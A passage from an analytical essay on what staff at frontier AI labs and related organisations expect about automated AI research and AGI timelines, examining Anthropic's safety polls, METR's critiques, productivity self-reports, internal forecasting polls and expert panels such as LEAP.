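| Academics pay a price | Similar to their classmates in private | Readier to say what they already thought | Academics less sceptical in private |

Field and colleagues interviewed each person once, so they couldn't observe anyone changing their mind. A survey could start with PhD students and ask them the same questions every year, whether or not they joined a lab. It would also need to distinguish what people learn at a lab from what they would like to be true, perhaps by comparing staff who use unreleased models with colleagues who have similar shareholdings but no access. If only the first group becomes more optimistic, first-hand experience is probably the reason.

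### Field's reading a year later

By August 2026, Field found the case for concern harder to dismiss than when he started, and wrote that recursive self-improvement was "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype". He gave three explanations for the divide: selection, closeness to progress, and hype. He no longer listed embarrassment among academics, but he reported that the subject was gaining ground in universities and that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had hosted a workshop on it in 2026. If embarrassment had made academics reluctant to take the subject seriously, those interviewed now might be less sceptical.

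Parts of the essay claim more than the interviews support. Field writes that his interviewees don't disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, but the paper reports two who clearly dismissed it. He also writes that leading researchers "often sincerely believe" it is a few years away. That is the closest he comes to giving a timeline for lab staff, and he doesn't say how many of the seven believed it or what "a few years" meant to them.

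His evidence that events have confirmed the interviewees' expectations is also uneven. He lists AI matching top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a milestone passed since the interviews, but Participant 1 had already cited those results when interviewed. A better example is a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built, in which an AI agent changes a model's training code, runs the training, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Participant 25 had suggested watching for something similar, an AI that could train a small language model with very little human help.

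Field now wants the US government to run a standing programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the top AI companies, so that officials can learn what staff expect independently of their employers' public statements. Repeated interviews could show whether opinions change as people gain experience or see new models. They would be much more informative if interviewers also asked each person for the probability that a precisely defined automated researcher will exist by a given year, which the 2025 study left out.

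## Anthropic's polls of its own staff

When assessing how dangerous a new model is, Anthropic has sometimes asked its employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, now or within three months. This is close to the question missing from the 2025 interviews. It specifies a milestone and a deadline, and the people asked use the model at work. But Anthropic uses the polls to make a safety decision, not to learn what staff expect, and fewer than twenty people answered each of the two polls described below.

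### Why a safety decision came to rest on a poll

Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, one of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To show that a model fell short of this threshold, Anthropic gave it automatically scored research and engineering tasks. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which describes the model's tests, lists six such tasks in one group, including speeding up low-level code for chips, forecasting time series, training a language model and writing a compiler.

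Tests like these can rule out a capability but can't establish it. If a model fails a task that a junior employee could do in a week, it clearly can't replace that employee, but a model that passes might still be unable to do the rest of the job, such as noticing that an experiment answers the wrong question. Once models pass nearly all the tests, the results are no longer informative.

By February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this had largely happened. One experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task where Anthropic equated 300-fold with about 40 hours of expert work, according to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research therefore rested mainly on a poll of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. If Anthropic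 had become less confident that the model couldn't do this, its rules would have required a more comprehensive risk report.

### The answers about Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

In November 2025, Anthropic polled 18 employees about Opus 4.5, mostly from among the heaviest users of its coding tool. None of them thought the model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job. The median respondent said it doubled their output, while the mean answer was more than triple, so a few people must have given very high figures.

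Three months later, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, the company's grade for an entry-level researcher. It asked them to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model act on its own. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and later wrote that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". The accurate result after the follow-up was that fifteen people put the chance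 below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

The first answers may be better evidence of what staff expected than the final ones. Nearly a third of the 16 respondents initially rated the model above the lowest category. If they had been a random sample, the share of their colleagues who would have done the same could be anywhere from 11% to 59%. They weren't, and some may have misunderstood the question, but their first answers don't look like a consensus that replacement was far off.

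The final answers are also compatible with very short timelines. Anthropic asked about Opus 4.6 with better tools, so an employee could answer "unlikely" whether they were certain that the next model would replace junior researchers or thought replacement would take thirty years. Even if the poll works well as a safety check on one model, it provides almost no evidence about when staff expect an automated AI researcher.

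The table of contents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, lists the same six tasks but no staff poll. The February Risk Report covered Opus 4.6 and anything less capable, so Anthropic may have considered a separate poll unnecessary.

### METR's objections

METR reviewed the Risk Report in the spring of 2026, with access to the poll's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but didn't think Anthropic's evidence established this.

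METR considered the small sample a minor problem and was more concerned about the answer options. An employee who saw a 1% chance of replacement had to give the same answer as one who saw a 49% chance. Even if all sixteen had given that answer without any follow-up, their average probability could have been close to 50%. For a decision about catastrophic risk, the difference between 1% and 49% matters far more than whether most people think an event is likely.

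The poll's presentation may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that their answers were a main input to the decision about ASL-4, the safety level under consideration. The heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could encourage employees to understate what the model could do.

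Following up only with the people who gave high answers could have a similar effect. Suppose two people misread the question and answered too high, while two others misread it and answered too low. Contacting only the high group corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the other two, which lowers the result even if nobody feels any pressure. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries to judge from.

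In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worried about "groupthink and professional/social pressure". Employees who like their company's products may find it awkward to call one too dangerous when their colleagues want to release it. But staff at a company that talks constantly about rapid progress might equally feel pressure to sound impressed.

METR's other serious objection was that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. It based this on a trial it ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

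That trial used much weaker tools than Opus 4.6, and METR's attempt to repeat it produced different results. In the new trial, which began in August 2025, developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR didn't trust these figures, because many developers would no longer take part, or left out tasks, if they might have to work without AI. The people and tasks that benefited most were therefore probably missing. The slowdown of early 2025 may well be over, but it still matters that experienced people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

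Unlike the other objections, this one suggests that the answers may have overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. The wording and the follow-up could have made the model look less capable, whereas the developers in the trial had overestimated AI. METR especially doubted that respondents could judge what a model they had barely used would do with better scaffolding. Because the errors could be in either direction, we can't tell whether the true answer was higher or lower than the reported one.

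METR accepted the conclusion about risk because of other evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use with no credible report that the model had automated a risky field of science. This evidence suggests that the people who answered "unlikely" were right, although a model could replace junior staff at Anthropic without automating a whole field.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the Risk Report to acknowledge the missing answer and add that the scaffolding improvements were "modest". It also recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a fuller account of how long respondents had used the model, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. Anthropic could make such a poll far more useful for this report by also asking each person for the probability that any AI system will be able to do an entry-level researcher's job by the end of 2027,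 2028 and 2030.

### What staff said about the future in August 2025

Anthropic came closer to asking about expectations in general in a larger study in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Most of the questions were about how they used Claude at the time. They reported using it in about 60% of their work and being about 50% more productive, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

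Their views of the future were less settled. Some were optimistic about the next few years but uneasy about the longer term. One expected AI to eventually do everything and make them and many others irrelevant. Another imagined being accountable for the work of one to a hundred copies of Claude. Others said that nobody knew what would happen and that the best preparation was to stay adaptable.

These answers describe at least two different futures, since a person who supervises a hundred AI agents still has a job, and probably still chooses what the agents work on, while a person made irrelevant by AI has lost both roles. Both futures could belong to the same forecast if supervision is a stage on the way to full automation, but the published findings don't include the dates or probabilities we would need to check that, or how many of the 132 held each view.

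The study shows that some Anthropic staff, speaking to their own employer, expected AI to take over their work eventually, and that this expectation didn't depend on AI already doing most of the job. If staff had extrapolated only from what they could delegate in August 2025, complete replacement would have seemed a long way off.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees now report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable unreleased model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. Infobae describes 12 as the upper end of the answers rather than the average.

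| When | Who answered | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | About 1.5 times |
| November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users, on Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times |
| Mid-2026 | Staff using Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| October 2026 | Staff using the best internal model | About 12 times |

The rows come from different groups and differently worded questions, so the table can't be used to estimate a growth rate. But a rise from 1.5 to 12 in fourteen months is too large to be explained by wording alone. Either the models became far more useful to these people, or people became far more willing to give high numbers, and probably both.

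According to Infobae, METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The individual and company gains can differ widely even if every answer is accurate. Suppose AI makes staff 6 times as fast at 55% of the work that sets the company's pace, and doesn't help with the rest. The company then moves about 1.8 times as fast as it would without AI. If staff productivity on that 55% doubled, making them 12 times as fast, the company would still move only about twice as fast as it would without AI.

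People may also confuse working faster with producing more value. In a survey of AI users published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR had doubts about these answers too, and its own staff gave comparatively low estimates.

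Company records can be used to estimate the productivity gain without relying on self-reports. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as useful and concise as before, he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. His estimate depends heavily on that assumption. For example, if research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double output. But if each new line were worth only half as much as an old one, output would be only about 1.6 times as high as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

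### What METR found inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the best outside check on these impressions, estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That is well below the gains staff report in their own productivity, but it supports them on the direction of the change. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On this question, the enthusiastic staff seem to have had information that well-informed outsiders lacked.

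Part of that information came from unreleased models. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

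The result is less certain than the interval implies. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated. METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how reassuring that evidence is.

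The assessment isn't a fully independent test of what staff believe, either. METR interviewed about 15 key employees and had access to internal surveys of how much each team thought AI was speeding it up. It found these "consistent with" a doubling, though hard to interpret. The benchmark scores can show that progress accelerated without relying on anyone's impressions. It is harder to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI, and for that METR used the accounts of the staff whose judgement we want to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

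Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. This supports one of METR's criticisms of the February Risk Report. METR had argued that ruling out full automation wasn't enough, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. By October, Anthropic's progress had apparently doubled in speed without any such replacement. The poll would have missed this change even if every respondent had answered correctly.

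The Indian Express reports that METR also saw some signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more. If it does, the question Anthropic asked 16 of its employees will become more relevant again.

Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version gave a central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is practically the same as 2, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

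In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

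Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

None of this is a forecast of when AI will do a researcher's whole job. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and continued progress could still leave people in charge of research. OpenAI's poll of 101 members of its research organisation has the same limitation, since it asked what coding agents were worth to them, not what the agents would replace. According to thezvi, the data Anthropic shared with METR did include forecasts of a future model's metrics. People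 at the company therefore do make numerical predictions about AI progress, and asking them when they expect an automated AI researcher would be a small further step.

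## Anonymous polls at OpenAI, Conjecture and METR

A few organisations have asked their staff to predict dates, which Anthropic's safety polls didn't do. OpenAI is the only frontier lab among them, and its one well-known result is from 2020. The others are METR and Conjecture, an AI-safety company in London. People who write about AI sometimes treat staff at these two as insiders too.

### OpenAI's yearly vote

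By 2020, OpenAI's employees were voting every year on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable and autonomous as a person. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, the journalist Karen Hao (2020) wrote that staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond and that their estimates differed widely. She reported that "half the lab bets it is likely to happen within 15 years", or by about 2035.

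This figure is hard to interpret because "likely" is ambiguous. If people voted for the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, the lab's median was about 2035. If they voted for the year by which they were 70% sure of it, their own medians would have been earlier. An automated AI researcher is also a different milestone from AGI and could arrive first.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because staff voted before ChatGPT existed and most of OpenAI's current employees joined later. It does show that staff at a company trying to build AGI disagreed about when it would arrive, since around half didn't call it likely before 2035.

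Results from every year's vote would be much more useful than one year's figure, because they would show whether the lab's predicted dates moved forward after each new model. Staff turnover could also change those dates, though.

### Conjecture's poll of April 2023

Conjecture published far more detail about its poll. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reports 23 responses, 18 of which included a date for AGI. One of the other five respondents rejected the question's premise.

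Sala used the definition of AGI from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and asked each person for a probability curve instead of a single year. The respondents' medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, and the most common were 2030 and 2035. All of them put at least a 25% chance on AGI by 2030. They agreed much less on the year by which they gave AGI a 75% chance, which ranged from 2029 to 2300, with a median of 2039.

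Connor Leahy founded Conjecture to work on AI safety on the assumption that AGI was coming very soon, and a company like that attracts people who agree with its founder. Conjecture's staff would probably have given early dates whether or not AGI was near.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Conjecture's staff had a 90% chance of giving early dates if AGI was near and an 85% chance if it wasn't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was near should raise that only to about 51% after seeing early dates in the poll. If the chances were 60% and 20% at a company that hired people without regard to their timelines, the same answers should raise the reader's estimate to 75%.

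The objection applies more to the poll's question about risk than to its question about dates. Sala also asked for the probability that uncontrolled AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 70%, and nobody answered below 10%, as we might expect at a company founded because of that fear. But the two most common AGI dates fell on either side of the Metaculus forecast at the time, 2031.

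Sala thought the respondents had probably anchored on that forecast. If so, their own views may have been more extreme than their answers. Going by the published numbers, though, Conjecture's staff expected AGI at about the same time as outsiders who forecast as a hobby.

### Two informal polls at METR

Nikola Jurkovic polled METR's staff while interning there and reported the result in a forum comment. He wrote that more than half of METR's employees had a median date for AGI before the end of 2030. He defined AGI as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023.

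Another forum user asked whether "more than half" referred to all employees or only to those who had answered. Jurkovic replied that his method "wasn't super robust" and that he hadn't wanted to sound overconfident, but his best guess was that around 80% of employees had medians before 2030. He didn't publish the number of respondents or the spread of their dates, so we can't tell whether the typical median was 2027 or late 2030.

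The definition is also a problem. One commenter pointed out that some people think many remote jobs are already easy enough to automate, while others strongly disagree. Two employees who expect the same progress in AI could therefore give different dates because they disagree about how hard jobs are to automate. The same commenter asked for a forecast of when AI would substantially increase AI R&D, which would have been closer to our question. Many AI researchers could do their jobs remotely, but AI could automate 95% of remote jobs without automating research, or automate research years before it reached 95%.

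In late 2025, Jurkovic asked METR staff how high METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the best model completes half the time, would be by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. Jurkovic called the poll very rough, and thought the group was close to representative but might have slightly shorter timelines than the rest of METR.

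The two averages imply a median forecast of about 22 hours. At the time, METR's highest published measurement was 2 hours and 42 minutes. If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 10 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every four months would have taken it to about 26 hours, so the respondents expected something close to the faster pace.

### How the time-horizon forecasts have fared

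The 16-hour forecast looks accurate so far. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

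It is unclear whether any model has passed 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of these measurements, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because it had too few that were hard enough to show where the best models fail. Jurkovic's respondents had anticipated this problem, and gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have an unambiguous answer.

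For the same reason, nobody can yet score the 32-hour forecast. In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduced an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd is right, an outcome that METR's staff gave a 29% chance may already have happened. But he extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index, and METR hasn't measured a time horizon that long.

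At least one METR employee soon suspected that such forecasts were too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which the employee thought was too low a month later.

METR's staff could forecast the time horizon well and still be years too early about AGI and remote jobs, because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% reliability at Google only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, and at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's own tasks was four hours.

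### What the two organisations can stand in for

Conjecture's and METR's staff are better treated as informed outsiders, who follow AI closely and often know people at the frontier labs. Their polls don't show what people inside the labs expect, but they are useful for comparison. If a proper survey found that most lab staff expected AGI by 2030, the METR poll would be a reason to doubt that they had learned this from working at a lab, since METR's staff seem to have reached a similar view outside the labs.

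In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own employees reported the smallest gains from AI of any group, so their short timelines probably didn't come from being unusually impressed with AI in their own work. However, they may be more cautious in estimating those gains.

They also lack some of what lab staff know. Even with their short timelines, they hadn't expected Anthropic's acceleration, as thezvi noted.

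### Newer polls of people in the industry

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is the right population for our question, though people disagree about whether Microsoft belongs on the list. But AIWI wants to know what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking up and how they can report problems. Its description of the survey mentions no question about timelines. AIWI plans to publish a report.

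AIWI recruits through channels that give it some idea of who is responding, asks questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious responses. It doesn't ask for proof of employment, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

The organisers of the 2025 Cerebral Valley conference in San Francisco did ask for a date. Heath reports in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* that more than 300 attendees took the anonymous survey. Most were founders of AI companies, followed by investors, then journalists and other industry professionals, including engineers. Heath mentions no check on where they worked and gives no separate results for frontier labs.

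The organisers asked when the independent expert committee in Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement would declare AGI. The most common answer was 2030. Heath took this to show little faith in near-term progress, though he acknowledged that the complicated arrangement might have affected the answers. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 and still think the committee would need two years to agree on it. It is also odd to treat 2030 as a late date at this conference when people usually cite the same year at METR as evidence of short timelines.

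Leaders in AI safety answered another poll in 2026, at a small summit for people working on existential risk. One reader commented on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* that such a group selects for people who are highly concerned about AI and probably, to a lesser extent, for people with short timelines. Conjecture's poll has the same problem, except that the selection there came through its founder rather than an invitation list.

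Anthropic's August 2026 poll of 1,334 staff was far larger than any of these. But the forecasts of AI's abilities in NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* are all for 2030, and none is about an automated AI researcher.

### What anonymity fixes

Lab staff have reasons to be careful about what they say under their own names. An insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". The Information reports that until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. People who remember that policy may still hesitate to speak openly.

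Some views circulate privately before anyone states them in public. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a company chat that "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. This was only one employee's account of what colleagues were saying, and it was about danger rather than dates, but an anonymous poll could pick up opinions of this sort that a collection of public statements would miss. Many staff who take a position also want privacy. Of the 1,134 signatures that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied from that employee statement in July, 267 were anonymous.

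Removing employees' fear of speaking openly could make the dates they give earlier or later. An employee of a company about to sell shares to the public might be reluctant to say that dangerous AI is two years away, but just as reluctant to say that it is thirty years away, because that could make the company look overvalued.

Respondents also need to be anonymous to their employer, not just to readers. Anthropic published its Opus 4.6 poll without names, but it was able to contact the five people whose answers raised concerns. Anyone who expected to be contacted had a reason to choose a safer answer.

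### What anonymity leaves unsolved

Anonymous surveys can still get few responses from busy people. About 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey of technical workers responded, although the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. METR paid roughly 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. Lab staff may be even harder to recruit with payments because they earn a lot.

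If a share *r* of the staff respond and a share *s* of those respondents hold some view, the true share among all staff is between *rs*, if no one else holds it, and *rs* + 1 − *r*, if everyone else does. For example, if 70% of respondents expect an automated AI researcher by 2030, the true share is between 56% and 76% with an 80% response rate, but between 1.4% and 99.4% with a 2% response rate. These limits allow for extreme differences between people who answer and people who don't, but an anonymous pollster has few ways to show that the differences are small.

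The other problem is that outsiders may pose as lab employees. People who care enough about AI to pretend they work at OpenAI probably don't have average views about it. If 100 real employees answer an online survey and 40 of them expect automated researchers by 2030, adding 25 impostors who all give that answer would raise the result from 40% to 52%.

Checking identities makes this harder to do but reduces privacy. In its own description of the survey, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it doesn't record anything that identifies a person, but a nervous employee has to take that on trust.

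In an anonymous poll, one organisation could confirm that each person works at a lab and give them a single-use code without recording who received which code. Another could collect the answers and check the codes. This would keep out most impostors and stop anyone from answering twice. But staff would have to identify themselves to a stranger first, and those most afraid of their employer might be the most likely to refuse.

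## Expert panels, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Expert panels largely avoid the impostor problem because their organisers choose whom to invite and know who answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes close to the comparison we need, since it includes 20 people from leading AI companies who answer the same questions as academics, economists and policy researchers. But its organisers mainly compare professions rather than employers, and their question about AGI sets a much higher bar than an automated AI researcher. Forecasting websites and betting markets reveal even less about lab staff because people can use them without saying where they work.

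### Lab staff on the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, began LEAP in June 2025 and surveys the panel's members about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also polls 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

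FRI looked for industry participants among contributors to the most advanced models and employees of AI companies that had raised a lot of money. Invitees could recommend others. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accurate forecasts, so members have some reason to report what they really expect, at least on questions that are resolved early.

Twenty of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is only roughly the number of frontier lab staff, because Nvidia mostly sells chips and the list leaves out xAI.

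People in industry were the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 on FRI's expanded list, only 57 (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with about 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 11% of the policy specialists. The total of 76 also includes people who were referred or whom FRI reclassified after learning where they worked. Lab staff seem to have been especially reluctant. Employees of the ten companies behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

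Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving lab employees' answers more weight, which raises the employees' share of the panel to 16%. They also adjust for several other traits, including ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI. Such ties were twice as common among respondents as among invitees. None of these adjustments changes the main results much.

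Lab staff could disagree sharply with the other experts without much effect on the average. The experts put an average chance of 23% on the world in 2030 looking most like a "rapid" progress scenario, the one closest to what lab leaders predict. If lab staff had said 60% and all the others 20% (invented numbers), raising the labs' share from 8% to 16% would move the average only from 23% to 26%. Weighting also can't show whether the lab employees who answered think like the ones who ignored the invitation.

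The comparison between professions has a similar weakness. Murphy and colleagues find small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy specialists, few of them statistically significant. But almost three quarters of the industry group work outside the five leading companies. Even if all 20 people at those companies forecast faster progress than everyone else in industry, the industry median would move only as far as the 18th or 19th fastest forecast among the other 56 members. A separate table for the 20 would be far more informative, though it would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on any yes-or-no question even if FRI had drawn the 20 at random.

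A second survey has much the same problem. The respondents to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) included employees of frontier AI companies, according to Swedroe's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that 27 of the 560 participants were AI industry specialists. But Karger and colleagues combined these specialists with 25 policy experts when comparing forecasts of AI progress to 2030. The combined group leaned somewhat more towards rapid progress than the superforecasters did, though Klement on Investing stresses that people disagreed widely within every group.

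### LEAP's forecasts for AGI and for long software tasks

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 contains the dates closest to our question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that, before 2100, most LEAP members will agree AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
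| Year in which this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year in which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

Experts gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, but people often leave out that assumption when they quote the panel's AGI dates. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century, or 40%. The conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60%, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

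FRI's AGI also has to do much more than research. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. It must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and most LEAP members must agree that it meets all these conditions. (A footnote to the same post describes a system that beats top human performance, which is a stricter standard.) If a lab automated its own research with a system that it kept to itself and that cost fifty times a researcher's salary to run, the question would remain open. An employee could therefore consistently expect an automated AI researcher in 2029 and FRI's AGI in 2050.

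The forecasts for eight-hour software tasks are closer to research work, though a model that reached that level could still fail at choosing what to study. They also show how quickly the panel's expectations can become outdated. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. Naam later put the same model at four hours, which would already exceed that forecast.

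An earlier wave, in November and December 2025, was devoted to AI R&D. The results that stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concern coding scores, hiring and company valuations. For instance, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to make up 7.8% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in 2040, slightly more than the current 7%. Some panel members attributed the low figure to AI and others to the economy, so people with opposite views about automation can make the same forecast.

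On a benchmark of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had collectively solved three. The advance was smaller than it looks in percentages, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

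Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

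This is a reason to treat LEAP's late dates with caution, but a weaker reason to adopt the leaders' dates. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast, even without special knowledge. Eighteen months of successful forecasts are also weak evidence about dates in the 2030s or 2040s. And Todd scored chief executives, whose public forecasts may differ from what their employees believe.

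### Surveys of researchers who publish

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four and defends their design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The third had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old.

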